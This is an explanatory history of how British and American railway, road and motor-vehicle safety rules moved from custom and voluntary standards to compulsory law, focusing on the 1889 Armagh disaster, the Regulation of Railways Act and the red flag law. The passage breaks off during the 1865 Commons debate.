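# How railways, roads and cars came under compulsory safety rules, and what that history says about governing AI

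## What a transport safety rule is and how it becomes compulsory

A transport safety rule is a requirement meant to prevent deaths and injuries, placed on people who build or operate trains, ships and road vehicles or maintain roads and tracks. Such rules cover, for example, the strength of a brake, the competence of a ship's pilot and the colour of a signal lamp. Most of the familiar rules are now law, but few were at first. Railways and motor cars were in everyday use for years, often decades, before governments made uniform signals, licences and equipment compulsory. In the meantime, railway companies, towns and drivers developed their own habits, some of which later became law almost unchanged.

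A *standard* is an agreed specification, such as the meaning of a red light or the sign shapes in the American Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). It may be voluntary, or a legislature may write it into law. A *mandatory rule* has a law and a penalty behind it. A specification can be a voluntary standard for thirty years and then become a mandatory rule with no change in its wording.

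### The vehicle, the operator and the road

A government that wants fewer collisions at a junction can regulate the vehicle, the operator or the road. It can require every car to have working brake lights, every driver to hold a licence, and the highway authority to put up a stop sign of a set design. Railway rules fall into the same three groups, with track in place of road.

The choice determines who pays and who is responsible for a failure. An early British railway company usually owned both the track and the trains and employed the drivers, so one order to its directors could cover all three. On a public road, one person owns the cart, another may be driving it, and a public body repairs the surface. Much of the difference between railway law and road law follows from this.

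### Why some rules spread by custom

Suppose two drivers, A and B, are driving towards each other on a narrow road, and each must steer left or right. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) takes this game from a paper by the economist Robert Sugden. In the table, each driver gets 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision, with A's result listed first.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
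| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side of the road is better than the other, but both drivers need to make the same choice to pass safely, so this is a *coordination* problem. The game has three Nash equilibria, meaning combinations from which neither driver gains by departing alone: both keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side at random with even odds. The random equilibrium is bad because half of all meetings end in a crash. It is also unstable. If a share *p* of oncoming drivers keeps left, a driver who keeps left passes safely with probability *p*, and one who keeps right does so with probability 1 − *p*, so left becomes the better choice as soon as *p* passes one half. A slight local majority is enough to bring everyone else to the same side without police enforcement.

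Economists call the result a convention. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". It argues that conventions often grow out of accumulated precedents, and uses European rules on which side of the road to drive on as a main example.

Brakes are different. Suppose, for illustration, that good brakes cost a vehicle's owner 3 units and prevent 1 unit of harm to the owner and 3 to the other driver. Fitting them leaves the owner 2 units worse off and the other driver 3 units better off.

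| | B fits good brakes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A fits good brakes** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A comes out 2 units ahead by not paying. B reasons the same way, so both end at 0 when they could each have had 1. Custom doesn't solve this, because a driver surrounded by careful people has just as much reason to save the money. A rule requiring good brakes is *protective*, meaning that it puts a cost on one party for the benefit of another. If an owner without good brakes faces a fine *F* and a probability *q* of being caught, fitting them becomes the better choice once *qF* exceeds 2, whatever the other driver does. If nobody enforces the law, *q* is zero and the fine has no effect. A small fine with frequent inspection can work as well as a heavy fine with hardly any.

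The pattern is common in technologies other than brakes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and private, and its harms delayed, diffuse and collective. The people who would pay for a protective rule therefore know who they are, while those who would gain from it are scattered and may not yet know that they would benefit.

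Many rules both coordinate and protect. Agreeing that red means stop is pure coordination, but actually stopping delays the driver by a minute and protects somebody else. Protective rules therefore usually need compulsion, though protective equipment can spread without a law if it saves its owner enough, or if insurers and customers insist on it.

### Roads before engines

Before steam and petrol vehicles, the parish was the main road authority in England. Parishioners owed days of compulsory labour on the roads each year, and local property taxes paid for the rest. From the seventeenth century Parliament began to move the busiest routes out of this system by setting up turnpike trusts, local bodies that could charge tolls and had to spend the money on the road. UK Parliament's *Turnpikes and tolls* dates the first such Act to 1663, for a stretch of the Great North Road between Hertfordshire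 and Huntingdonshire. The second came only in 1695. The busiest period was 1751 to 1772, and by 1836 Parliament had passed 942 Acts for new trusts in England and Wales, covering about 22,000 miles, a fifth of the network. Bogart (2003) puts the 1830s total at roughly 1,000 trusts with 20,000 miles, or 17 per cent, so on either count the parishes kept most of the mileage.

The trusts were more about upkeep than safety, but they brought a form of vehicle inspection to the public road. According to Tring Local History Museum, trustees took over one part of the London to Chester road from the local justices in 1706, and a later Act called for weighing machines at the toll gates. Heavy carts broke up the surface, so the law regulated vehicles to protect the road.

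The rule of keeping left had a different origin, which Commercial Motor, a trade paper, describes as a custom "from time immemorial". The first written orders applied where traffic was most crowded. In 1722 the Lord Mayor of London ordered carts and coaches entering the City over London Bridge to keep to the west side and those leaving to keep to the east, so that all traffic kept left. An Act of 1756 made the bridge's rule statute law. In New South Wales, a Governor's order of 15 August 1820, in the collection of Museums of History NSW, required drivers to keep left "as directed in England" or face a fine of up to ten shillings.

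Fines are needed partly because a convention doesn't enforce itself on every driver. The New South Wales order complained that drivers were letting their cattle wander across the road, some of them on purpose. The payoff table assumes that a driver who meets another on the wrong side suffers for it, but a man with a heavy wagon may expect the other driver to get out of the way. Neighbouring places can also settle on different customs. In Italy, a 1901 decree left the choice to each province, and Milan kept left while the nearby province of Como kept right. Each custom was stable, but a driver going from one to the other had to change sides. Only a government could make them match, and Mussolini's did so by decree from 1923.

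For England and Wales the general rule came with the *Highway Act 1835*, which also shows how far road law had got before the motor vehicle. It reached all three objects of regulation:

- *The vehicle.* A cart or wagon had to carry its owner's name in legible paint.
- *The operator.* Nobody could drive more than two carts at once, and two only if a single horse drew each. Furious driving was an offence, and so was failing to keep to the left when meeting another carriage.
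- *The road.* Parish surveyors had to keep the highways in repair, and as Wikiwand's *Highway Act 1835* explains, a court could order them to finish the work within a set time.

A driver who broke the keep-left rule risked a fine of up to £5, or £10 if he owned the vehicle, and up to six weeks' hard labour if he did not pay. The law on driving was enforced only after an offence, so a carter needed no test or licence to drive, and no official inspected the cart before it went out. Most of the Act has since been repealed, but the British government's *The road user and the law*, an annex to the Highway Code, still lists it among the statutes the Code draws on.

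### From local practice to general duty

Keeping left went from habit to local order to national offence. Many safety rules took a longer road, and the usual stages are these:

1. *Local practice.* A company, town or bridge authority settles a habit for itself.
2. *Voluntary standard.* An association or a manual publishes a common specification, and anyone may adopt it.
3. *Duty to report.* The law makes operators tell a public body about their accidents or equipment, without telling them what to install.
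4. *Power to order.* A public body may impose a requirement on a particular operator or place.
5. *General legal duty.* The requirement binds everyone in the trade or on the road, with a penalty for breach.

Street traffic is a late example of the fourth stage. The Public Health Acts Amendment Act, 1907, as given in the Irish Statute Book, allowed a local authority to prescribe the line that drivers had to keep at crossings in particular congested streets. The authority needed the Secretary of State's approval, and a driver committed an offence only after a constable had given a warning.

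The third stage produces evidence, but it can look weak because a company may report a hundred accidents and change nothing. Somebody has to read the evidence, which is why the *inspectorate* is important. This is a public body of technical officers who approve equipment, investigate accidents and publish findings. In 1933 the lawyer John Willis contrasted preventive officers of this sort with the common law, which "waits for you to commit the sin and then pounces". The historian Oliver MacDonagh repeated the remark in a study that started a long dispute over how this kind of government grew.

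MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, offered a general model of how regulation developed in Victorian Britain. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) sums up the debate that followed as one over whether regulation grew out of ideology, above all Jeremy Bentham's reforming philosophy, or out of circumstances that the public came to find intolerable. Parris (1960), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, welcomed the attempt at a model but set out to reappraise it. Jennifer Hart attacked MacDonagh and others as a Tory school of history, in terms that Gowan, in *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, calls "vitriolic". Both sides agreed that inspectors mattered a great deal.

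Steam boilers are a good test of any such scheme. Mill engines exploded often, and in the 1850s engineers and owners in Manchester formed an association to prevent explosions through voluntary inspection. Insurers later offered cover and inspection together. The association told the Home Secretary that explosions had killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, compared with 244 railway passengers. Bills failed and a select committee sat in 1870 and 1871, but Parliament did not pass an Act until 1882. The Act provided for official investigation of explosions, including the non-fatal ones that coroners had no power to examine. The second and third stages therefore came in the expected order. The timing fits less well with the idea that intolerable facts bring on reform, because by the 1850s boilers were already killing more people than the whole textile industry under the Factory Acts, which had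 had government inspectors since 1833.

The five stages are therefore a hypothesis to test against each case. The rule of keeping left reached the last stage without any duty to report. A legislature may also act before there is any practice to copy, or repeal a duty it has imposed, and either would be evidence against the hypothesis.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The *pacing problem*, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it, can help explain why the law comes late. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up. As a result, a rule may no longer fit the machine, or there may be no rule at all. Motor traffic grew fast enough to show the difficulty. The Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor traffic* (1963) puts the first motor vehicle on British roads in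 1888 and counts nearly 400,000 by 1914.

Some of the delay is deliberate and reasonable. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1* points out that regulators who rush to write rules for an invention may find that it never catches on, or may get the rules wrong because they have too little information.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the *Collingridge dilemma* in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology it is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then other technologies, businesses and habits depend on the technology in its existing form.

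Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a parliament that could legislate overnight would solve the pacing problem and still face the dilemma, because it would not know what to enact.

Collingridge himself used the car as an example. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changing the design and use of cars was easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but change is hard. The parliamentary record partly supports this account. When a member of the Commons asked about the danger to health from motor cars in July 1906, he meant dust (Hansard, 1906). But the Royal Commission on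 Motor-cars reported that same month, and its proposals included special speed limits for towns and dangerous corners and a stronger duty to stop after an accident (The Spectator, 1906). Unlike the harm from lead in petrol, collisions were foreseeable, because people had known for centuries that runaway carriages injure pedestrians.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* makes much the same distinction. When a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism, regulators have usually known enough to act in time.

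Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled. Since prediction fails, he argued, people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo, and should keep other options open. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that in the early years nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have priced monitoring it either. Croy's answer is that knowledge comes gradually, and most technologies are at a stage between ignorance and "too late". A duty to report accidents suits that stage rather well, because it costs little and does not commit anyone to a design.

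A rule can become hard to change. It once made little difference which side of the road people used, but by the 1960s each country had built its junctions, bus doors and headlamps for one side. Sweden switched from left to right on 3 September 1967, some years after its voters overwhelmingly rejected the idea in a referendum. Britain considered the same change in the late 1960s and decided it would be unsafe and too expensive.

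## Signals and brakes on British railways, 1840 to 1889

A train driver who saw an obstruction could not steer round it as a coachman could, and a heavy train at speed took a long way to stop. Byles (1910), in *The First Principles of Railway Signalling*, derives the need for signals largely from this difference. A driver could not see far enough ahead to keep his train safe, so somebody on the ground had to tell him whether the line was clear.

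The first railways had little of this. Trains were few and slow, and staff along the line treated them like mail coaches, clearing the way when one was due. Where the West London Railway crossed the Great Western on the level, the West London train had to wait for the Great Western train due at about the same time, however late that was, because nobody at the crossing could find out where it was.

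### Keeping trains apart by the clock

As traffic grew, companies posted men at junctions and stations to signal to drivers. They called these men policemen, and later gave them fixed signals on posts to work. To stop one train running into the back of another between stations, the policemen kept a *time interval*:

1. When a train passed, the policeman put his signal to danger and left it there for a set time, perhaps five minutes. Any train that arrived in that time had to stop.
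2. For a further period he showed a caution signal, or stopped the driver and told him which train was ahead and how long ago it had passed.
3. After that he showed "all right", and the next train could go by at full speed.

The policeman knew when a train had passed him but not where it was now. Suppose a goods train passes him at 10.00 at 20 miles an hour, and he lets an express follow at 10.10 at 40. The goods train is over three miles ahead by then, but the express will catch it at 10.20, less than seven miles down the line, unless one of the drivers changes speed. If the goods train has broken down after two miles, the express will reach it in three minutes. The only protection left is a guard running back along the track to wave a flag.

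A longer interval between trains reduced the risk but held them back when the line ahead was empty. Timekeeping was also poor. Warburton writes in *The Railway Inspectorate* that Captain Melhuish, one of the first government inspectors, found in 1840 that clocks in different towns disagreed by ten or fifteen minutes. Melhuish suggested that every railway use London time.

### The block system, interlocking and continuous brakes

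The *block system* replaces the interval of time with an interval of space. The company divides its line into sections, with a signal box at the start of each, and admits only one train at a time to a section. The electric telegraph made this practical, because a signalman could now learn from the next box that a train had arrived. Mange (1898), in the *Revue générale des chemins de fer et des tramways*, sets out the usual British procedure for a double line with signal boxes at A and B:

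1. The signalman at A asks B, by a code of bell strokes, whether the line is clear for an express.
2. If it is, the signalman at B repeats the strokes and turns the needle of an instrument to "line clear". His colleague at A may now lower the signal.
3. As the train passes A, the signalman there rings again, and the one at B turns the needle to "train on line".
4. Once the train is at least a quarter of a mile past B, or safely in a siding, the signalman at B rings "train out of section". Only then can A offer him another train.

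If the express breaks down halfway, the train behind waits at A for as long as it takes.

Block signalling is nearly as old as the telegraph. Pigg, in *Railway "Block" Signalling*, traces its beginnings to December 1839, on the Great Western line out of Paddington. For years companies used it mainly for tunnels, inclines and other awkward places. In the winter of 1843 to 1844 the staff at Blackwell telegraphed to Bromsgrove that a passenger train was approaching and got the answer "Keep her back; goods not here yet." Many railwaymen derided the general principle. They thought it would block traffic and feared that drivers would grow careless. Once companies had divided their lines into short enough sections, the system let them run more trains. Byles considers it established on the main lines of the leading railways by about 1870.

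*Interlocking* addressed a danger that the companies had partly created. At first, a policeman walked to each signal, and to each set of points (the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another), to work it. The story goes that around 1846 a policeman at Watford ran a wire from a signal to his hut to avoid the walk. Others copied him, but the levers for the points stayed out on the line, so a man could now clear the signal, forget to set the points and send a train down the wrong track. Interlocking prevents this by bringing all the levers into one frame and connecting them mechanically. The signal lever will not move until the points are set correctly, and the points then stay locked until the signal returns to danger. Byles dates the first such frame to 1856, at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in London. Semaphore arms were becoming the usual form of signal, and a railway engineer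 borrowed them for a street signal at Westminster in 1868.

A *continuous brake* lets the driver brake every vehicle of a train from the engine. Early trains had hand brakes on the tender and in the guard's van, and usually none on the carriages in between. The American writer Charles Francis Adams reported that in trials on the North Eastern Railway in 1877, trains with continuous brakes stopped from 50 miles an hour in an average of 15 seconds (text on LitRes).

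There were two kinds of continuous brake, and the difference between them mattered a great deal at Armagh. With the simple vacuum brake, the driver sucked air out of a pipe running the length of the train, and the vacuum pulled the brakes on. If the pipe broke, air rushed in and the brakes came off. With an automatic brake, the vacuum, or compressed air in the Westinghouse design, held the brakes off while the train was running, so a broken pipe put them on.

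Each of the three devices reduces a different risk, so none can replace another. The block system prevents a train from hitting the one ahead on the open line, provided that signalmen and drivers obey it. Interlocking prevents a signal from conflicting with the points. A good brake stops a train in a shorter distance once something has gone wrong, and an automatic brake also holds carriages that break away.

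### What the inspectors could order

Parliament began by regulating new lines. An Act of 1840 allowed the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce, to appoint railway inspectors, and required companies to report certain accidents. The inspectors were officers of the Royal Engineers, and the Inspectorate recruited from that corps until 1988. From 1842, if an inspector thought a new passenger line unsafe, the Board could postpone its opening month by month until the company had corrected the faults.

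This power was strong because a company that had spent its capital building a line wanted to start collecting fares. The inspectors used it to set written requirements, which they first circulated in 1858. In 1860 they added the grouping of levers and some elementary rules for interlocking. Byles notes that they insisted only on things the better companies had already tried.

But the power ended when a line opened. An inspector who could refuse a quiet new branch because it lacked interlocking could not require interlocking on a busy old main line. The Board had to rely on persuasion, except that it had some authority over level crossings and, from 1868, over the means for passengers to alert the crew.

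Three Acts in the 1870s gave it more to persuade with:

- *1871, accident inquiries.* Under the Act, which is in the Irish Statute Book, an inspector could enter any railway's premises, summon its managers and staff and demand answers. The Board had to publish the report. The inspector still had no power to interfere in a company's affairs.
- *1873, signalling.* Companies had to make returns of their block working and interlocking. The form in the Irish Statute Book asked for the number of cases in which a company had, and had not, met the inspectors' usual requirements.
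- *1878, brakes.* The Railway Returns (Continuous Brakes) Act added returns on the continuous brakes in use, the miles that passenger trains ran with and without them, and their failures.

The 1873 form was clever because it made companies count their own shortcomings against a standard they had no duty to meet on their older lines.

### Pressure without compulsion

An inspector's report normally gave the cause of an accident and named the equipment that would have prevented it. If the company ignored the advice and had another accident, the next inspector could point to the first report. After a fatal accident at Cowdenbeath in Scotland in 1882, the inspector complained that the North British Railway had not adopted the block system on its Fife branches, despite repeated and urgent appeals.

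Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, cited that case in the Commons in 1886, when he introduced a bill to make safety equipment compulsory. The debate, recorded in Hansard, is a good guide to how far pressure had worked. Anthony Mundella, then President of the Board of Trade, told the House that at the end of 1885 companies worked 9,583 of their 10,479 miles of double line, or 91 per cent, on the block system. Sir Joseph Pease, a railway director, said that interlocking was going ahead on every line. Brakes were further behind. Channing claimed that the London and North Western, one of the greatest companies, still had an "antediluvian" type on nearly half its rolling stock. One of its directors indignantly rejected the claim.

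The missing 9 per cent belonged mainly to companies with little money. Mundella described two railways that ran side by side. One was well equipped, while the other, which paid no dividend, had no interlocked signals at work and suffered accident after accident. Joseph Chamberlain, an earlier President of the Board, could do nothing until the second company asked Parliament for further powers, and then he insisted on the equipment. Channing thought that a government department should not have to enforce safety "by stratagem and obstruction".

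He also doubted that the returns were accurate. The Somerset and Dorset Railway had declared that it worked its single line under a strict block and staff system. After a fatal accident in February 1886, an inquiry found that an official in Bath was arranging by telegraph where trains should pass each other. The usefulness of a duty to report depends on how well someone can check the reports.

The inspectors also had a written standard for brakes. On 30 August 1877 the Board sent the companies a circular asking, among other things, for brakes that acted instantly, worked throughout the train and applied themselves if something failed. Earlier that year, a Royal Commission had recommended giving the Board wider powers. Chamberlain included them in a bill in 1884, but it failed, and Channing's bill of 1886 did not become law either.

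### Armagh, 12 June 1889

On 15 July 1889 Sir Michael Hicks Beach, by then President of the Board of Trade, answered a question in the Commons about an accident five weeks earlier. As Hansard records, he confirmed that the Great Northern Railway of Ireland worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements.

Major-General Hutchinson of the Inspectorate investigated the Armagh disaster, and Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002) reproduces his report. A Sunday school excursion was to go from Armagh to Warrenpoint. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had instructions for 13 vehicles but found 15. He objected, and by his account the station-master replied that other drivers did not grumble about excursion trains. McGrath then decided that his engine could manage without a second one.

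The train left at about 10.15 and climbed a gradient of 1 in 75 more and more slowly. It stopped some 200 yards from the top, at about 10.35. The rest took only minutes:

1. A chief clerk named Elliott, who was in charge of the excursion, decided to divide the train, take the front five vehicles on to the next station and come back for the other ten.
2. A guard put stones behind some of the wheels and uncoupled the train behind the fifth vehicle. This parted the brake pipe. Since the brake was not automatic, the rear ten vehicles now had only the stones and the hand brake in the last carriage to hold them.
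3. To get started, McGrath let the engine roll back slightly. It bumped the rear portion, the wheels crushed the stones, and the ten vehicles began to run down the hill towards Armagh.
4. The ordinary 10.35 passenger train had meanwhile left Armagh at 10.39. It was more than 20 minutes behind the excursion, so the staff had kept the time interval. They had no means of knowing that the excursion had come to a stop.
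5. The crew of the second train saw the carriages coming from about 500 yards away and braked to roughly 5 miles an hour. The runaways hit the engine at perhaps 40.

The collision destroyed the last three carriages of the excursion and threw the wreckage down a 46-foot embankment. Staff had locked many of the doors, as was common with children's excursions. Hutchinson counted 78 dead by 8 July, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and 260 injured. ORR, the present rail regulator, and *Armagh Rail Crash* in Grace's Guide both give the usual final figure of 80 dead.

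The line was single-track, and the company had a safeguard against head-on collisions. To enter a stretch of line, a driver needed either the one staff assigned to it or a ticket showing that the staff would follow. But this allowed two trains to travel in the same direction separated only by a time interval.

Hutchinson put most of the blame on Elliott. The company's rule book required a guard to go back 1,200 yards to protect a stopped train, and not to leave his van on an incline until he was sure the brake would hold. Elliott followed neither rule. Hutchinson also repeated the climb with the same engine, a similar train and an experienced driver, and reached the top without difficulty. In another test, the hand brake held the rear ten vehicles with the help of just one stone. The old equipment could therefore have been adequate with more competent people.

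He concluded that an automatic brake would still "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, because it would have gone on as soon as the pipe parted. He claimed less for the block system, which would have kept the second train at Armagh and let the runaway carriages slow on the level before they hit anything, but would not have stopped them from running away.

### The Regulation of Railways Act 1889

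Hicks Beach used the report and the inspectors' findings on the accidents of 1888 to argue for a bill. He told the Commons on 2 August that, of 16 accidents at sidings in 1888, three were due to the lack of strict block working and two to the lack of an efficient continuous brake. Hansard shows little resistance to this part of the plan. The bill became law on 30 August 1889, eleven weeks after the accident and twelve years to the day after the circular on brakes.

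Section 1 of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* allowed the Board of Trade to order a railway company to do any of the following, within a time that the order had to state:

- *(a)* Adopt the block system on any or all of its lines open to passengers.
- *(b)* Provide for the interlocking of points and signals on those lines.
- *(c)* Use continuous brakes on all trains carrying passengers. The brake had to meet five conditions:
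  - *(i)* it acts instantly, and both the driver and the guards can apply it;
  - *(ii)* it applies itself if its continuity fails, which ruled out the Armagh type;
  - *(iii)* it can act on every vehicle, whether or not that vehicle carries passengers;
  - *(iv)* the crew use it in daily working, and do not save it for emergencies;
  - *(v)* its materials are durable and easy to maintain.

The Board could allow exceptions. Before making an order, it had to consider the amount and kind of traffic on the line and hear the company. If a company disobeyed, the Board could go to the Railway and Canal Commission, which could enforce the order as if it were its own.

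Clause (c) is an early example of a *performance standard*, a rule that states the result a product must achieve and leaves the design to the maker. Lord Balfour told the Lords on 22 August that the Board did not intend to name any particular brake and, according to Hansard, added that several in regular use already met all five conditions. Clauses (a) and (b) are looser because they name a method without defining it. According to Byles, the orders did not define it either.

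The Act imposed no duty on anyone until the Board made an order. The Board made orders across the industry, so in practice its power over individual companies became a general duty.

The Board of Trade gave the Great Northern of Ireland 18 months from 20 November 1890 to finish all three jobs. At the end of 1890 the company had the block system on 14 per cent of its double line and less than 9 per cent of its single line, and adequate interlocking in 125 of 473 cases. The Board authorised £60,220 of new capital for the work, or about £111 a mile on a system of 541 miles. Hansard gives the £60,220 figure for June 1891.

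Small lines could get easier terms. The Festiniog Railway in Wales ran trains with half a dozen goods wagons in front, a few passenger carriages in the middle and 70 to 85 slate wagons behind. Festipedia's *Day Log/1890-11-14* records that the Board sent the railway a draft order with some exemptions, although the inspector wanted the railway to comply on both brakes and block working.

### Accidents before and after

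Mundella had given the Commons these figures in 1886 for passengers killed while travelling:

| Year | 1874 | 1875 | 1879 | 1880 | 1881 | 1882 | 1883 | 1884 | 1885 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 76 | 17 | 75 | 29 | 23 | 18 | 11 | 31 | 6 |

The total for 1879 includes the deaths from the collapse of the Tay Bridge in Scotland, which killed everyone on the train. No signal or brake could have prevented the collapse. The risk of death per journey fell from one in 5.5 million in 1874 to one in 116 million in 1885.

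Much of the improvement came before the law required the equipment, while companies were installing it under pressure from inspectors, the public and their own accident bills. But some companies had done very little, which an average doesn't show. The collision at Armagh killed more passengers than all the accidents from 1882 to 1885 in Mundella's table combined.

According to Mange, companies worked every double line on the block system by 1898. No passenger died in a train accident in the United Kingdom in 1901. Warburton's later figures are also low, with 6 deaths in 1920, 13 in 1926 and 4 in 1932. The Act was not the only cause, since track and rolling stock were improving too. Its clearest effect was on the lines whose owners had resisted years of advice or could not afford to follow it.

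### The companies' case against compulsion

The railway directors who spoke in 1886 asked for a select committee rather than opposing Channing's bill outright. They and their allies objected on grounds of cost, responsibility and invention.

Pease put the annual cost of block working at about £120,000 on the Great Northern in England, and considerably more on his own North Eastern. Henry Robertson, an engineer who had raised money for lines in Wales, was more worried about poor districts, where a company might already have spent all its capital. He wanted a second class of railway, with lighter rules for slow trains.

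Companies had some reason of their own to spend the money. One recent accident had cost the Caledonian Railway £55,000, when the fares on the train came to about £10. But by Channing's figures, compensation for injuries came to between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny per train mile, under 2 per cent of the 30 pence or more it cost to run the train. This gave a poor company little reason to re-equip a whole line. Robertson's argument about poor railways was still reasonable, and Parliament partly accepted it. The Act allowed exceptions and extra borrowing, and the Light Railways Act 1896 lowered the standards for cheap local lines.

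Some worried that directors would stop thinking about safety if officials did it for them. After the Tay Bridge disaster, Chamberlain had similarly warned against substituting "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office" for that of the engineer. Channing answered that directors already carried little responsibility. After a fatal accident, the person put on trial was usually a signalman or driver, often one who had worked too many hours.

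The companies still chose the equipment, wrote the working instructions and answered for failures. If anything, the Board had too little say. In 1892, after serious collisions at Birmingham and Leeds, an MP asked about a bell signal that let a train approach even though the station ahead was blocked. Companies often used it in ways the inspectors had protested against. Hansard records that the minister could not say on the spot whether the Act allowed him to forbid it.

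Edward Stanhope, a Conservative MP, feared that the Board's powers would end up "stopping invention among railway engineers, and stereotyping present systems". That had not happened when Mange made his survey, nine years after the Act. He found that practically every company had its own block apparatus, and that several were trying out electrical locks which kept a signal at danger until the next box released it.

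It had not brought much improvement either. About 94 per cent of the lines Mange surveyed still used the simplest instruments, and nothing physically stopped a signalman from clearing his signal without permission. Mange thought the French equipment gave better protection against human error. In 1915 signalmen at Quintinshill in Scotland forgot a train that was standing on the main line, and the resulting collisions killed over 200 people. ORR notes that companies made wide use of track circuits only after the inquiry into that accident. These circuits detect a train electrically and can lock the signals behind it.

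### Couplings in Britain and the United States

The Act of 1889 did least for railway workers, who were in the most danger. Mundella's figures showed 6,584 of them killed over eleven years, about 600 a year. Many died while coupling wagons, which required a man to step between the buffers, where he could be crushed. Hicks Beach's first bill of 1889 covered coupling, but he withdrew those clauses after what he called "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard, 23 July). Another MP blamed the private owners of wagons more than the railway companies. Esbester, in *Business, the State, and Railway Employee*, finds that the state took only limited action on railway workers' safety before an Act of 1900 gave the Board of Trade power to make rules for it.

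In the United States, several states had passed coupling laws by 1886, and Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. It required railroads in interstate commerce to fit couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Trains also had to have enough power brakes for the driver to control their speed from the engine. The deadline was the start of 1898, but the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, extended it to August 1900. By the Commission's count, about 430 workers died coupling cars in the year to June 1893, and more than 11,000 were hurt. In 1902 fewer than 200 died and fewer than 3,000 were hurt, although the workforce had grown by about a third. Total deaths among railroad workers rose slightly over the same years, so the fall in coupling deaths is hard to attribute to a general improvement in safety.

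## The red flag law for steam road vehicles, 1861 to 1896

Railway companies ran their engines on their own land, but steam engines on public roads had to share the road with horses. By 1860 most road engines were *traction engines*, heavy machines that hauled loads or worked on farms. A ploughing engine stood at the edge of a field and pulled the plough across on a wire rope. Contractors owned the engines and hired them out, so the engines had to travel by road between farms.

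### The Act of 1861 and the Banning Orders

Parliament called these vehicles locomotives, and its first law for them was fairly generous. The *Locomotive Act 1861* allowed 10 miles an hour on the open road and 5 in towns and villages. It also cut their tolls to the rate for horse-drawn traffic. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, writes that as an immediate result, the number of road steamers of all sorts grew faster.

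Section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861* let the Home Secretary ban a type of engine everywhere, or all engines in a particular district, if he thought they were dangerous or inconvenient to the public, or wore out the roads. He published each order in the London Gazette, and anyone who broke it could be fined up to £10.

Agnew (2020) finds that these "Banning Orders" increasingly hampered farm work from 1862. Opponents of engines in a district would apply for a daytime ban, and the Home Secretary would ask the chief constable whether the complaint was justified. A minority of residents in the Eastry district of Kent got an order this way. After a similar case in 1865, a critic in the Leeds Mercury wondered whether the chief constable who objected strongly to steam engines had ever seen one.

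Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that he had never banned engines outright. According to Hansard, his orders generally allowed them on the road only between ten or eleven at night and six or seven in the morning. Under such an order, a ploughing engine that finished a field at noon had to wait until at least ten at night to travel by road to the next one. Grey thought the farmers' complaint reasonable.

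### The red flag as a concession to engine owners

The red flag law came out of a campaign by the engines' supporters. A delegation opposed to the Banning Orders put its case to Grey in February 1865, and the next month three MPs introduced a bill to remove his power to make them. The bill became law on 5 July. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* gives a more familiar account, that carriage operators and the railways lobbied for the Act. They may well have wanted strict terms, but the farmers' grievance better explains why the bill was introduced.

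Engine owners gave up speed in return for being allowed to travel by day again. Lowering the limit from 10 miles an hour to 4 lengthened a contractor's two-mile move between farms from 12 minutes to half an hour, a small drawback compared with the benefit of being able to set off in the morning. The same change added three hours to a 20-mile haul and was ruinous for anyone hoping to carry passengers.

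Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints the main rules of the 1865 Act:

1. At least three people had to work the engine, and a fourth if it drew more than two wagons. The *Locomotive Act 1861* had required two, and a third for the wagons.
2. One of the crew had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with "a Red Flag constantly displayed". He had to warn riders and drivers, signal to the engine driver when it was necessary to stop, and help horses to pass.
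3. The crew could not sound the whistle for any purpose, open the cylinder taps within sight of anyone in charge of a horse, or let steam blow off on the road.
4. The engine had to stop instantly if the walker, or anyone else with a horse, raised a hand.
5. It had to carry two lights on the front at night, and the owner's name and address.
6. It could not exceed 4 miles an hour on the open road, or 2 in a city, town or village.

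The rules applied to every locomotive driven by steam or by "any other than Animal Power". This broad wording made little difference in 1865, because practically every vehicle it covered was a steam engine.

### What the Commons thought the walker was for

Most of the rules were meant to stop horses from bolting. Hansard shows that when the Commons considered the bill on 26 April 1865, members argued at length about how the person walking ahead of the vehicle could best prevent this.

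The bill's sponsor, Holland, added the words "on foot" so that the lookout would have to walk and could do his job better. Sir Baldwin Leighton agreed that the lookout had to be made to go ahead, since otherwise he would chat to the man on the engine. Fellowes wanted him 100 yards in front. John Hardy supported the longer distance because a carriage driven fast down a narrow lane might reach the engine before anybody could react. Sir William Miles replied that at 100 yards the engine driver would often lose sight of the lookout, and Sir John Shelley also thought the distance too great.

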